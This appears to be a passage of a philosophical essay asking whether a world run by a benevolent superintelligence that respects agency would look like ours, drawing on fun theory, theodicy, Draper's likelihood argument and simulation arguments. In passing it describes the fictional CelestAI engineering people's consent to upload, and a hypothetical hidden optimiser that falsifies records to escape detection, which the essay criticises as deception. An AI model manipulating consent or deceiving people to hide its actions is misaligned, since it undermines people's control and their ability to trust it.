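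Yudkowsky replies that he doesn't want to become a more passive kind of thing. This is a good reason for him, but not for people who do want to, and an optimiser could give both what they want. But nobody can judge such a change fairly afterwards. When one reader said that people turned into pure pleasure, even for a short while, wouldn't want it to stop, another answered that people with jelly in place of their brains wouldn't object either. As with the experience machine, what people say beforehand is the safer guide, and an optimiser should start with changes they could easily undo.

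Small changes to a person's mind can also add up. *Technology will destroy human nature* lists features that human societies share, including jokes, gossip, envy, hospitality and mourning, and predicts that most people will think at least some are worth keeping. It warns that as technology loosens the constraints on minds, people will be tempted to become a kind of Spiegelman's monster, the viral RNA that shed most of its genome in an experiment that supplied everything it needed to copy itself. Someone who removed her boredom, then her envy, then her grief might approve of each step and still end up as a person she would never have agreed to become.

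Another objection is that human preferences may be too coarse to reward much optimisation. A reader called Roko argued that a brain can hold only a finite amount of information about what it wants, and that the preferences a group shares will typically contain less information than those of any one member. Once an optimiser had dealt with ageing, depression, boring jobs and other common complaints, the result would look roughly like the Culture, and the optimiser would have little left to guide it. Roko wrote out a wish of about 330 characters, which included understanding all of science and falling in love with the most compatible person in the world, and estimated that it contained about 330 bits of information. That is less coarse than it sounds, because 330 bits can single out one possibility among about 10^99. Another commenter thought the figure was much larger, since the wish relies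 on concepts already built into English.

Vladimir Nesov answered with the example of π. A short formula fixes every digit, including the ones nobody has calculated, so a finite mind can have definite preferences about things it can't yet imagine. Roko replied that the later digits make almost no difference to the value of π, and that later days in utopia might likewise add almost nothing. Nesov suggested thinking of the digits as arriving over time, so that each could matter as much on its own day as the first did. Nesov's picture seems to fit a life better, since a dinner a thousand years from now will matter to whoever eats it.

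If Roko is right, at some point further help stops making a person's life better by her own standards, and the optimiser can leave everything beyond that to her without making her life worse. The conflict between agency and enjoyment would then be small. If Nesov is right, the optimiser could go on improving her life, but only by working out preferences she hasn't formed yet. Roko thought curious people would form theirs partly by accident. Someone might see a flock of birds, wonder what it would be like to live as a swarm, and try it. An optimiser that could foresee this would have to decide whether the birds flew past, and that decision would affect which preferences she formed.

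### Games when nothing needs doing

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits considers what people would do if they had no needs left. He defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer, for example, wants to get a ball into a hole. She could carry it there, but the rules forbid that, and she accepts the rules because they make golf possible.

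In Suits's utopia, machines supply every good on request, nobody has psychological troubles, and scientists have nothing left to discover. A man who likes carpentry can still build a house by hand, though a machine would give him one at once, and by Suits's definition he is then playing a game. Games remain because nobody else can satisfy the player's wish. An optimiser could put a golfer's ball in the hole, but then she wouldn't have got it there herself under the rules. Secretly nudging the ball would spoil her achievement even if she never found out.

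None of this requires chance, since someone who is certain to finish a crossword is still playing. It doesn't require a limit on enjoyment either, because players give up the efficient way to reach the goal rather than their enjoyment. Suits's definition also helps with the tempting corridor. Climbers still go up the Aiguille du Midi, although a cable car runs almost to the top, because they want to climb it and the cable car isn't an easier way to climb. The players who resent an easy route through a video game may not have decided whether to make avoiding it a rule.

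Chosen obstacles make effort necessary, but they don't show that the goal is worth the effort. Suits himself recognised this. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper imagines utopians who decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living, and who persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-built ones. *Amputation of Destiny* similarly argues that the Culture's games have no enduring consequences for a person's life story. Running a restaurant in utopia would be more worthwhile than playing golf, because real people would eat the owner's food and some of them would become friends. That might be enough for an owner who doesn't mind that her guests could eat just as easily without her.

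### Bostrom's layers of defence

Bostrom discusses the same problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a "solved world", in which technology has matured, institutions work well and no practical task needs human effort. Even leisure loses some of its point. People who exercise to stay fit could take a pill, and people who enjoy finding good things in shops would get better things from a machine that knew their taste. People could also redesign their minds so that nobody would have to feel bored.

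He then builds up what would still be worth having, in five layers. They differ in how much agency they need:

| Layer | What it contains | Does it need agency? |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Life feels wonderful | No |
| Texture of experience | People feel this way while taking in beauty, knowledge and other things that merit attention | No |
| Absorbing activity | People do things for their own sake | They must act, but the results need not depend on them |
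| Artificial purpose | People take on goals that they can reach only by their own effort | Yes |
| Social and cultural ties | Other people and traditions give them things to do that no machine can do for them | Yes, and other people need it too |

Bostrom regards the first layer, pleasure, as an enormous good even on its own, so an optimiser could do a lot for people without giving them any agency. Artificial purposes are much like Suits's games, except that people in a solved world could use technology to give themselves a strong desire to succeed. If a person did this herself, the purpose would be hers in much the same way as a habit she had trained herself into, but if the optimiser chose the desire for her, it would be hard to say that she was directing her own life.

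Social ties are a less contrived source of purpose. Suppose a friend asks the owner to cook his birthday dinner herself. No machine can do that for her, however well it cooks, because the friend wants the dinner to come from her. He needs her in a way that no one needed the Culture's citizens, and nobody had to give up a better meal to create that need. Social ties also bring some uncertainty, since the friend is free to ask someone else.

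The power to redesign minds weakens the argument for the limit claim. Someone who could set her own mood might feel wonderful while losing at chess and still care about winning. Her results would depend on what she did but her enjoyment would not, so the optimiser could respect her agency without reducing her enjoyment. She would lose some of the guidance that feelings give, and many people would refuse the power to set their own moods, as about half of those asked about Hindriks and Douven's pill refused to take it.

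### A world made to fit one person

The online story *Friendship is Optimal* (2012), by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, describes an optimiser that takes the first four of these layers very seriously. A games company builds an AI called CelestAI to run an online game based on *My Little Pony*. CelestAI's fixed goal is to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. It can't upload or alter anyone without their consent, but it is extremely good at obtaining consent, and it persuades almost everyone to upload their minds. It then gives each person a world to suit them, with challenges at the right level and companions created to be their good friends.

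A person in one of these worlds makes real decisions, and many have consequences. If she studies, she learns, and if she neglects a friend, the friend may be hurt. She also enjoys herself and isn't bored. But we can apply the test from the money example and ask what CelestAI would have done if she had been going to choose differently. It would have offered her other challenges and friends, and brought her to about the same level of satisfaction. She controls what happens within a day, but CelestAI decides in advance roughly how good her life will be, so this is top-up help with satisfaction as the target.

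The AI could avoid some of this by creating companions with minds of their own, who might come to dislike her, and then not interfering in the friendship. One commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* proposed a similar arrangement, in which superintelligences would run simulated adventures for people and fill them with real digital minds who care little about status. These companions' admiration would be real, and they wouldn't resent learning that their memories were made up. Every person would have someone to impress. But the companions' own agency would be in doubt, because someone would have designed their desires to make them content with a supporting role.

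Consent doesn't settle the matter either, because CelestAI can arrange for people to give it. If it would have tried another approach after a refusal, a person's answer affected only the timing. Her influence is also limited to her own world. A restaurant owner in a shared world can change a street, annoy a rival or give a young cook his start. In a world made for her alone, she can affect only the people the AI put there for her benefit.

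The story doesn't show that satisfying people's values must turn out this way. If someone values steering her own life, an AI that really satisfied her values would have to stop correcting for her choices. CelestAI's goal also goes beyond satisfying values, since it includes ponies, which most people never asked for.

### Boundaries and the best outcome

Both Yudkowsky and CelestAI start by asking what kind of life is good for people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, asks instead which decisions belong to whom. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants to turn everything into paperclips. Carlsmith points out that a strict utilitarian with enough power would do something similar, replacing people's inefficient bodies with whatever produced the most pleasure. Both the AI and the utilitarian lack niceness, which he takes to include giving other people's preferences some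 weight of their own, even when one doesn't share them.

Carlsmith imagines a group of law-abiding people whose main hobby is making paperclips, which they store in boxes in their own gardens and garages, bothering nobody. A liberal would leave them alone. She would do the same for Alicia, who spends her money on noise music, and for Jim, who watches trashy television in a drunken haze, even though Jim would get more pleasure from Mozart. Carlsmith calls a preference about what others do within their own sphere a "meddling preference". Theories that rank whole worlds by how good they are tend to imply many such preferences, because what people do in their own sphere affects the ranking.

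An optimiser that respected boundaries could tell Jim about Mozart, but it couldn't make him listen. It would therefore have to accept the limit claim about Jim, for a reason that has little to do with fair contests or being needed. Respecting the boundary doesn't require the optimiser to make his life worse or less certain, and the principle would allow him guaranteed delight if he wanted it.

Boundaries don't guarantee that outcomes depend on people's choices. The AI in *Free to Optimize* that hands a woman $250 crosses no boundary if she can refuse the money. Someone who cares about agency therefore has reason to want both boundaries and outcomes that depend on people's choices.

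Carlsmith accepts that boundaries have exceptions. People may not torture children in their own living rooms, and he expects the same rule to protect digital minds on home computers. He also admits that many questions about the ethics of ownership are unsettled. Respecting boundaries works best where people already agree on what belongs to whom, but an optimiser may have to divide up a great deal that nobody owns yet.

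In a later version of Carlsmith's example, the paperclip enthusiasts gain most of the power legally and peacefully. Everyone else keeps a private sphere that is extremely large by today's standards, but most of the reachable universe becomes paperclips. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, though a very different kind of wrong from killing people and taking what they have. It might justify competing with the enthusiasts, but not attacking them.

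William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, that on most plausible moral views only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. Even a world of free, rich and happy people could miss nearly all of it through a single moral mistake, perhaps about digital minds or how to use the resources of space. One way to see this is to treat the value of a future as several factors multiplied together. If there are five factors and each reaches 80 per cent of its best level, the total is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. This result depends heavily on multiplying the factors, since adding them would give the same future a score of 80 per cent.

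If they are right, an optimiser that leaves the large decisions to people may give up most of the value it could have secured. A companion essay, *Convergence and Compromise*, considers whether people might avoid this by coming to agree about what is good, or by trading with those who want something different. But the loss would mainly be in total value across the universe, and much of it would concern beings who don't exist yet. People alive now could have as much enjoyment as they are capable of while controlling only a small part of the reachable universe. The essays therefore give an optimiser a strong reason to restrict people's power over distant galaxies, but hardly any to manage the restaurant.

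### How the accounts compare

| Account | Must enjoyment be uncertain? | Must the optimiser supply less enjoyment than it could? |
|---|---|---|
| Real challenge | Only in close contests | No, because people can't get this enjoyment any other way |
| Living by one's own strength | No | Only if someone prefers effort to an easier pleasure |
| Closing tempting options | No | For a moment, but perhaps not over a lifetime |
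| Hopeful expectation | Yes, for the person but not for the optimiser | No |
| The complaint about the Culture | No | Yes, where people want others to need them |
| Suits's games | No | No |
| Bostrom's layers | Only through ties to other free people | Not if people can redesign their own moods |
| CelestAI's tailored worlds | No | No, but people lose control over how well their lives go |
| Carlsmith's boundaries | Only because other people are free | Yes, when people choose less for themselves |
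| MacAskill and Moorhouse | No | Not for people alive now, though freedom may cost the universe a great deal of value |

Most of the limits in the table are ones people choose for themselves. The complaint about the Culture is the exception, because the owner's wish for people to need her cooking limits what her guests get to eat.

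## Whether such a world could be told apart from ours

A world designed according to fun theory or its rivals would be far more pleasant than ours. Anyone who claims that a benevolent optimiser's world would look like ours therefore has to show that respect for agency would lead the optimiser to create a much harsher world than those theories describe.

The best case for the claim starts from rule-based help. Suppose an optimiser chose good, stable rules for the restaurant owner's world long before her birth and then stayed out of people's lives. If her freezer breaks on a Friday night and she begs for help, none comes. She may work hard for ten years and still go bankrupt because a new road takes her customers elsewhere. The optimiser can't make an exception for her without making one for everybody in her position. So, like people in our world, she would live under laws that made no exceptions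 for her, where requests went unanswered and good work often earned nothing.

In *Beyond the Reach of God*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky accepts that a benevolent power might not grant every request. He grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and believed in God as a child, but he never expected God to bring him a lemonade from the refrigerator. Likewise, if somebody claimed to have built a benevolent superintelligence and it didn't give him a banana when he asked for one, he says the claim could still be true. Parents don't give children everything they ask for, and he doesn't want to become a creature that gets whatever it wants without having to plan, act or think.

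Yudkowsky doesn't think a benevolent power would allow every harm. A loving parent who hopes her toddler will grow up self-reliant may let him burn a finger, but she won't let a car run over him. People can argue about how bad things must get before a benevolent power steps in. But Yudkowsky suspects that anyone who believes in a power that never steps in is just protecting the belief from evidence.

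Yudkowsky pictures a world with no such threshold using Conway's Game of Life, a computer program in which simple rules turn the squares of a grid on or off depending on their neighbours. In principle, the grid could contain thinking beings. If God watched over our world, God could stop anyone from running a version that tortured them. But even God couldn't change the mathematical fact of what would happen if the rules ran untouched. In that imaginary world, people would fall ill only because viruses had evolved too, and a conqueror could murder a million people and live more happily than most. Yudkowsky then asks whether this world sounds like ours.

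A defender of rule-based help can fairly reply that an optimiser which never intervenes has no threshold for intervening. But the optimiser still chose the rules, knowing roughly what they would lead to. It could have saved many toddlers without stopping a single car, for instance by making small bodies much tougher. The defender now has to explain why an optimiser that cared about people would have chosen these rules.

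### Fun theory as a reply to theodicy

Yudkowsky calls fun theory "the fully general reply to religious theodicy". Theodicies often defend God on the grounds that freedom, responsibility and self-reliance require hardship. A fun theorist takes those goods seriously and asks what sort of world would supply more of them. Yudkowsky thinks ours does badly even by that standard. Malaria, for example, doesn't make a farmer more self-reliant. She can't plan her year or dig her field while she has a fever, and she can't make any more decisions if the disease kills her.

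A reader of his summary of the series pointed out that fun theory could also support religion. If he worked out a fairly complete version and found that this was the best of all possible worlds, he might have to stop being an atheist, though he didn't expect that to happen. Nobody has finished fun theory, so nobody can say exactly how much illness or failure the best world would contain. But one clear improvement is enough to rule our world out, and removing childhood leukaemia would be one if people's lives would be just as free and interesting without it.

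Another reader compared Yudkowsky's utopia to the Garden of Eden without the forbidden fruit. He thought that obeying the good means nothing if evil is physically impossible, and that the real question is why a good God would create a world with some chance of turning out like ours. Someone replied that an Eden people could return to after leaving would surely be better than one they could never return to. This seems right, and it applies beyond Eden. Agency requires that people can make mistakes, but not that the mistakes be permanent. A cook who can throw away a ruined sauce and start again has more control over her dinner than one who gets a single try.

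### Hume's four improvements

In his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), David Hume listed ways in which a designer could have made a kinder world. The book's three characters discuss what we can learn about God from nature. One of them, Cleanthes, suggests that a benevolent designer with great but finite power might produce a world like ours because necessity limits what it can do. A superintelligence resembles this designer more than it resembles the all-powerful God of theology. Another character, the sceptical Philo, replies that nearly all suffering depends on four features of the world, none of which looks necessary.

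Animals act partly to escape pain, but Philo thinks a drop in pleasure would have worked as well. A thirsty animal would then feel less delighted instead of tormented. This is like moving all of someone's feelings into the range from 8 to 10. She may get less precise information about how things are going, but severe pain can also make her worse at running her life, because someone with a raging toothache can think about little else.

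Philo also objects to the way general laws govern everything. He grants that if God adjusted each event individually, nobody could use reason to plan. Yudkowsky's case for stable rules relies on the same point. But Philo argues that nature already looks irregular because people can't see most of its causes. Someone who could see those causes could do a great deal of good without anyone noticing. Fleets on useful errands could always have a fair wind. A small change to Caligula's brain in infancy might have turned him into a good emperor, and one higher wave might have drowned Caesar and saved the liberty of Rome.

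An optimiser that respected agency would have reason to avoid some of these changes. If it had a secret policy of drowning ambitious generals, it would be controlling Roman politics. But sparing a child a fatal mutation wouldn't undo anybody's choice. The optimiser could even do that through a general rule, such as making everyone's cells copy DNA more accurately.

Philo's third complaint is that nature gives every creature barely enough ability to survive, so that a small misfortune ruins it, whereas an indulgent parent would have left something in reserve. He adds that no species appears ever to have died out, but fossils have since shown that a great many did, which strengthens his case. For human beings he requests only a stronger inclination to work, so that everyone would be born with the diligence that some people acquire by habit and reflection. He goes too far in blaming almost all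 human ills on idleness, but his request is a serious problem for the likeness claim. Diligent people achieve more of what they set out to do, as do people with better health, memory or patience. Giving people more of these qualities would have increased their agency, so respect for agency can't explain why they don't have more of them.

Finally, Philo thinks the machinery of nature is badly adjusted. Winds help ships sail but turn into hurricanes. Rain falls too heavily or not at all, and useful passions such as anger run out of control.

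Philo expects defenders of the design to argue that changing any one of these things would make matters worse. An architect might say the same about moving any single door in a dark, noisy house with draughts in every room. Even if that were true, Philo would still blame the architect, because a skilled and well-meaning architect would have drawn up a different plan.

Hume's character Philo argues that someone who already had solid proof that a good being made the world could keep that belief after looking at our world, by supposing that the being has reasons nobody knows. But someone who had only the world to go on could never infer such a being from it. Philo considers four possibilities for whatever caused the universe: it is perfectly good, perfectly malicious, divided between good and malice, or neither good nor malicious. The mixture of good and bad in the world counts against the first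 two, and the steadiness of natural laws counts against a struggle between opposed powers. He finds the fourth possibility, indifference, "by far the most probable".

The remaining possibility is a designer with limited power. Philo answers that a sensible builder doesn't start what he lacks the materials to finish, so such a designer should have made fewer animals and equipped them better. Limited power also raises a problem for the likeness claim. If an optimiser leaves people ill because it can't cure them, its world may well look like ours, but the resemblance doesn't come from respect for their agency.

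### Hick's case for danger and distance

The twentieth-century philosopher John Hick thought that people are unfinished and that the world is a place for "soul-making", where they develop their characters through their own choices. He thought sceptics were mistaken to judge it as a home for finished people. He imagined a permanent "hedonistic paradise" in which nobody could come to harm. If a robber took a million dollars from a bank, the safe would fill up again. A climber who slipped would float gently down. Natural laws would have to change whenever somebody was in danger, so there would be no sciences to study. No action could be wrong, because none could hurt anyone, and courage would have no point.

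The refilled safe is top-up help, and Hick objects to it for much the same reason as Yudkowsky objects to the $250.

Hick also defends undeserved suffering. If only the guilty fell ill, nobody would have much reason to feel sorry for the sick or to look after them, and people would behave well just to stay healthy. He also thinks God has a reason to hide, because people who lived in the obvious presence of an infinitely powerful being would feel compelled to obey. They need some distance from God to come to love God freely.

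This is the most serious support for the likeness claim, because a single purpose explains danger, unfairness and the absence of any visible helper. But Hick compares our world only with a paradise where nothing can go wrong, and there are many worlds in between. Climbers with stronger bones would still need courage if a fall could put them in hospital for a month. Nurses in a world without bone cancer could still show compassion to people with broken legs. Hick shows that soul-making requires some danger, but he doesn't show that it requires this much. He also accepts that nobody can show that each particular pain serves a good purpose.

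Suffering ruins people's characters as well as improving them, and some people die before they have developed much character. Hick knows that one lifetime is too short for his purposes. In *Evil and the Infinite Future Good*, he writes that a Christian theodicy has to take seriously a life beyond the grave, possibly with further scenes of soul-making. If so, the visible world would be only the first part of the design. An optimiser could in theory have built an afterlife, but anyone who relies on this is defending the visible world by appealing to something we can't observe.

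A benevolent optimiser would also want something different from Hick's God. It wants people to enjoy and direct their own lives, and neither aim requires heroic virtue. If bravery is valuable mainly because the world is dangerous, the optimiser could reduce the danger and with it the need for bravery.

Even God might not have needed so much hardship to make people good. In *The Problem of Evil*, Hick quotes the objection, familiar from the debate about Molina, that God could have made free people who always chose well. An optimiser could come close to this by giving everyone a kinder temperament from the start, without constantly arranging their circumstances. They would probably be no less free than people who happen to be kind already.

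### How to compare benevolence with indifference

Hume and Hick disagree about which world a good designer would make. In 1989 the philosopher Paul Draper proposed a way to handle this sort of dispute without settling whether God could have a reason for each evil. He asks which hypothesis would have led us to expect the pattern of pain and pleasure that we find. Internet Infidels, a website that collects arguments against religious belief, identifies *Pain and Pleasure*, published in *Noûs*, as the first statement of his argument.

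He compares theism with the *hypothesis of indifference*, on which the nature and condition of sentient beings on earth don't result from anything that benevolent or malevolent nonhuman persons have done. Pain and pleasure mostly help creatures to survive and reproduce. The pain of a burn, for example, makes us pull our hand away. We would expect this if the hypothesis of indifference were true, because natural selection shaped feelings as it shaped lungs, whether or not they were good for anyone. We would also expect useless pain as a by-product. Someone dying of burns may be in agony even though the pain can no longer help her survive or reproduce. A benevolent designer would have had a reason to stop the pain at that point, so we would expect fewer such cases if there were one.

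The same comparison works for an optimiser. Let B be the hypothesis that a benevolent optimiser which respects agency has been running our world, I the hypothesis of indifference, and E the evidence. Then:

P(B | E) / P(I | E) = [P(B) / P(I)] × [P(E | B) / P(E | I)]

The left side gives the odds of B against I after taking account of the evidence E. The first fraction on the right gives the odds beforehand. The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, is the probability of E under B divided by its probability under I. If E is a tenth as likely under B as under I, the ratio is 0.1 and the odds of B fall to a tenth of what they were. The likeness claim is true only if the ratio is close to 1.

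The philosopher Alvin Plantinga challenged the significance of Draper's conclusion. Draper answered that Plantinga hadn't shown that the conclusion leaves most religious belief unthreatened, and that it could be significant even if it did. Whoever is right, the idea that an optimiser already runs our world is harder to defend than religious belief. Religious people may have other grounds for their belief, such as an experience of God or an argument for a first cause, that could outweigh the evidence of pain. There is little comparable evidence for a superintelligence at work in our world, apart from the argument that we live in a simulation.

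### Features that separate the hypotheses

Unanswered requests and wasted effort don't help to decide between B and I, since we would expect them under both. The suffering of creatures that have no choices to protect is much more informative. Many religious people explain evil by saying that people misused the freedom God gave them. Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, thinks wild animals are the simplest case against this defence. Nobody's freedom required deer to burn alive in forest fires millions of years ago, or dinosaurs to choke on the ash from an asteroid. As he understands them, the theologian David Bentley Hart and C. S. Lewis both answered this by blaming demons, who misused their own free will. He also mentions old elephants, which starve when their last set of teeth falls out and can't prevent this by making better choices.

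An optimiser that cared only about people might ignore the elephants, though. That would be an odd sort of benevolence, but it would make animal suffering less surprising. It wouldn't explain the suffering of infants, because a baby with a painful and fatal disease has no plans for the optimiser to respect. Her parents do have plans, but her illness usually ruins those plans.

Disease also strikes people regardless of how they live. Hick would expect that, because he thinks compassion depends on it. Stable rules would also produce some disease of this kind, since a rule that spared the virtuous would have to depend on who they were. But an optimiser guided by agency would want people's actions to affect what happens to them, and an illness that comes whatever a person does weakens that connection. Some illnesses, such as dementia, also destroy the ability to choose.

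Our world also differs in having no visible limit on how bad things can get. A guarantee against misery would leave people with plenty to decide, so respect for agency gives an optimiser little reason to withhold one. Yudkowsky recalls reading a history of Nazi Germany and knowing that nothing had protected anybody from what happened. He also thinks the twentieth century would have gone differently if Hitler's parents had conceived an hour earlier, because a different sperm would have fertilised the egg. If so, millions of people lived or died because of an event that nobody chose or could have foreseen. A world arranged around human choices should depend less on such events.

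It is hard to prove that there is no floor on how bad things can get. An optimiser might allow genocide but never human extinction. Our survival is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it, because nobody would be around to notice if we had gone extinct. If a floor exists, it is well below anything most people would recognise as protection.

The last difference is whether people can learn the rules. Yudkowsky's stable rules help only people who can learn them, and for most of history nobody could learn the ones that mattered most. A peasant in the twelfth century could not have discovered that something too small to see was killing her children. However careful and hard-working she was, she couldn't tell which of her actions made a difference. Eventually working this out was a great achievement, but the optimiser could have left people plenty to discover without hiding the cause of the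 plague. Fun theory gives it a reason to keep some good surprises for later, but not to withhold information people need to stay alive.

The comparison also has to count pleasure. People enjoy music, jokes and sunsets, which do little for their survival compared with food. This slightly favours a benevolent designer, although evolution could have produced such tastes by accident.

The table combines these features, using invented numbers. Each probability is for a world that already has the features in the rows above, because an optimiser with a reason to allow one of these evils might have the same reason to allow the next.

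| Feature of the world | Chance under a benevolent optimiser | Chance under indifference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests go unanswered and good work sometimes fails | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Infants and animals suffer badly | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Disease strikes regardless of conduct | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Catastrophes have no visible floor | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| For most of history, nobody could learn what caused disease | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
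| People enjoy many things that do little for survival | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 0.04. Someone who first thought the two hypotheses equally likely would end with odds of 1 to 25, or a probability of about 4 per cent for the optimiser. Someone who first thought the optimiser ten times as likely as indifference would end at about 29 per cent. If a reader finds the suffering of infants less telling and raises that row's ratio from 0.1 to 0.5, the product becomes 0.2, which gives the optimiser about a 17 per cent chance from even odds. To get back to a ratio of 1, she would have to find good reasons for almost everything in the table.

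### Reasons too deep for us to see

Sceptical theists respond to arguments like Draper's by questioning whether people can estimate P(E | B) at all. They argue that an infinitely wise being could allow an evil for reasons people wouldn't recognise, so our failure to think of a good reason is weak evidence that there isn't one. The response seems reasonable for a superintelligence too, just as a beginner who watches a chess champion give up her queen shouldn't conclude that the champion has made a mistake.

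Hume had anticipated this, arguing that unknown reasons may save a belief in a benevolent designer that someone already holds on other grounds, but can't establish one. The more someone stresses how little people understand, the less entitled they are to draw any conclusion about what the designer is like.

The same appeal works equally well for a malicious designer. *Skeptical Demonism* compares both perfect goodness and perfect malice with indifference. Love and pleasure are surprising in a world made by a perfectly malicious being, just as cancer is in one made by a perfectly good being. But a believer in the malicious being can always say that it has reasons we can't see for letting people fall in love. If unknown reasons can rescue either hypothesis, they are no reason to prefer the good one.

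Sceptical theism undermines the likeness claim, which predicts that an optimiser's world would look like ours. If people know too little about a superintelligence's reasons to say that its world would contain less disease than ours, they also know too little to say that it would contain as much. A sceptical theist can say that an optimiser's world *might* look like ours, but she also has to allow that it might differ from ours in any of a great many ways.

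Anyone who appeals to unknown reasons also gives up the explanation that made the likeness claim interesting. That explanation was that an optimiser would leave the world roughly as it is out of respect for agency, which people do understand. If agency can't explain the baby's illness and some deeper reason must, agency no longer supports the claim.

### An optimiser that hides perfectly

Someone could instead hypothesise an optimiser that makes everything we can observe look exactly as it would if nobody were in charge. Any observation would then be equally probable under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1 and no evidence could change the odds between them.

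Adding conditions to the hypothesis helps it less than it seems to, because they lower its prior odds. Suppose someone gives a benevolent optimiser and indifference a 50 per cent chance each, and thinks that only one in 25 benevolent optimisers would make a world that looks just like an indifferent one. The perfectly hidden optimiser then starts with a 2 per cent chance, against 50 per cent for indifference. Since the two worlds would look the same, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 25, the same as in the table.

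An optimiser that hid its work, like Hume's secret benefactor, could do a little good without being noticed, but perhaps not much. If it prevented deaths, fewer people would die than the laws of nature lead us to expect. Suppose storms would sink 10 in every 1,000 ships if nobody interfered, and a hidden helper saves half of those that carry medicine. Nobody could detect its work in any one storm, just as a player can't tell that a game has altered the odds of a single attack. But over 100,000 voyages with medicine on board, about 500 ships would sink instead of 1,000, and an insurer would soon notice. The helper could avoid discovery by falsifying the insurers' records. It could also sink 500 other ships carrying medicine, but then it would have saved nothing overall.

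If the optimiser took over on a particular date, people would have an even easier test, because they could compare life before and after. Yudkowsky hopes for a future in which children still burn their fingers or miss out on a lollipop but are never in danger from cars. Historians in that future could easily find the year when children stopped dying.

Perfect hiding also conflicts with people's wish not to be deceived. An optimiser that says nothing about itself deceives people less than one that tells them no rescue is coming. But one that falsified records to stay hidden would be constantly lying to everyone about something most of them would very much like to know.

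Hick's reason for a hidden God doesn't clearly apply to an optimiser. People might feel they had to obey an infinite being in whose presence they lived, but an optimiser could announce that it exists, that it wrote the rules and that it won't make exceptions, and people could then go on with their lives. In Denisova and Cairns's experiments, players who knew that a game was helping them seem to have tried harder. This suggests that people can tolerate knowing about a helper, though a superintelligence might discourage them more than a game's adjustable clock.

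### If somebody is simulating us

Simulation arguments give people a non-religious reason to think that someone powerful made our world. The usual argument is that simulated people would have the same experiences as real ones, and that humanity, if it survives for a few more centuries, will probably create many simulations of its own past. Simulated people would then greatly outnumber the originals, so we are probably simulated. Every step can be disputed. Anyone who accepts them all should give a higher prior to a creator with enormous power over us, but the argument gives no evidence about whether that creator is kind.

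Philosophy Bear, a pseudonymous essayist, asks whether the people running such a simulation could be good. By a good person he means someone who doesn't cause substantial harm to others without a strong enough justification, which is a lower standard than perfect benevolence. He imagines complaining to his simulator, who replies that she has a research grant and limited computing power. If she created only blissful lives, she would learn nothing and lose her funding. She has tried to make sure the lives in her simulation are worth living, so she asks how she has wronged him.

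She may have a point, but she is using people to find something out, and their welfare is only a condition she tries to meet, so she isn't a benevolent optimiser. Defending the likeness claim requires a simulator who made a world like ours for the good of its people, and Philosophy Bear suggests three ways this could happen.

The first relies on variety. Suppose the simulators want to create as much happiness as possible but think that a second copy of a happy life adds little or nothing. They would begin with every sufficiently distinct life that is blissful throughout. When they ran out of those, they would move on to lives that began less happily, and they could move these people to a pleasant afterlife when they died. (Philosophy Bear notes that Scott Alexander has proposed a similar theodicy for God.)

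This depends on whether the simulators would ever run out of blissful lives, which Philosophy Bear admits is a problem for his theory. He cites an estimate by the philosopher David Chalmers that a kilogram of matter could simulate a hundred years of life for ten billion people. Our galaxy has a mass of about 1.5 trillion suns, or roughly 3 × 10^42 kilograms, so it could simulate about 3 × 10^52 lives of a hundred years each. (The essay gives a lower figure for the mass, 10^40.) But 175 independent yes-or-no differences between happy lives would give 2^175 combinations, or about 5 × 10^52, which is more than the galaxy could simulate. A happy person may or may not play the cello, have a twin or live by the sea, and it isn't difficult to think of more differences. Two lives that differed only in the cello might count as near-copies, and nobody knows how to measure variety, so this doesn't settle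 the matter. It does suggest that the simulators could fill a whole galaxy with different blissful lives before they needed to include any unhappy childhoods.

The second proposal is inspired by Nikolai Fyodorov, a Russian philosopher who believed that the living have a duty to raise the dead. Simulators who agreed with him would want to re-create everyone who had ever lived. Their historical records would be incomplete, so they would have to make a vast number of attempts. If the only way to produce a person's memories and character is to simulate her life, they would have to let her suffer again to bring her back.

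Of the three proposals, this one best explains why a simulated world would look like ours, since it would be a copy of ours. But the explanation has little to do with agency. The simulators would reproduce the plague because the original world had a plague, and the original world might have been as indifferent as Hume thought. They would also put people through the plague a second time. One commenter objected that language models can already produce good models of people from the past without simulating their lives. Such models are probably a long way from a resurrected person, but they make it less obvious that the simulators would have to reproduce every pain in a person's life.

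The third proposal is that each of us agreed to live in this world and then forgot, or would have agreed after hearing the full reasons for it. Philosophy Bear accepts that it is unclear whether the person who agreed would still be the same person as the one who suffers. People also can't change their minds. The restaurant owner who asked for a delightful August could call it off in September, but someone who has forgotten agreeing doesn't know that she may leave. If she never actually agreed, she depends entirely on the simulator's opinion of what she would have said. It is also difficult to imagine what a baby with three weeks to live would have agreed to, or why.

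Philosophy Bear also raises the possibility that some evils never happened. If we are in a simulation, the wars in our history books may be false memories, and the simulators might have much less to answer for than it appears. He doesn't take this argument very far, because anyone who doubts so much of the world also has to doubt the reasoning that led them to believe in simulations. He thinks people can only assume that things happen roughly as they seem to.

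One reader of the essay thought that good simulators would not make a world like ours. If our descendants concluded that it was wrong to expose simulated people to serious suffering, they would run hardly any realistic simulations of history, and we would probably be living in the original world. Philosophy Bear replied that a few rogue simulators could still create more people than ever lived in the real world. If that is true, whoever simulates us is less likely to be benevolent.

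A commenter in another LessWrong discussion argued that if a friendly AI is willing to simulate conscious beings at all, it should simulate more observers in blissful worlds than in worlds like ours. Suppose it runs 999 blissful worlds for every world like ours, all with the same population. (These numbers are invented too.) Somebody who knew only that a friendly AI was simulating her would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding herself in a world like this one. Finding ourselves here is therefore strong evidence against such a simulator.

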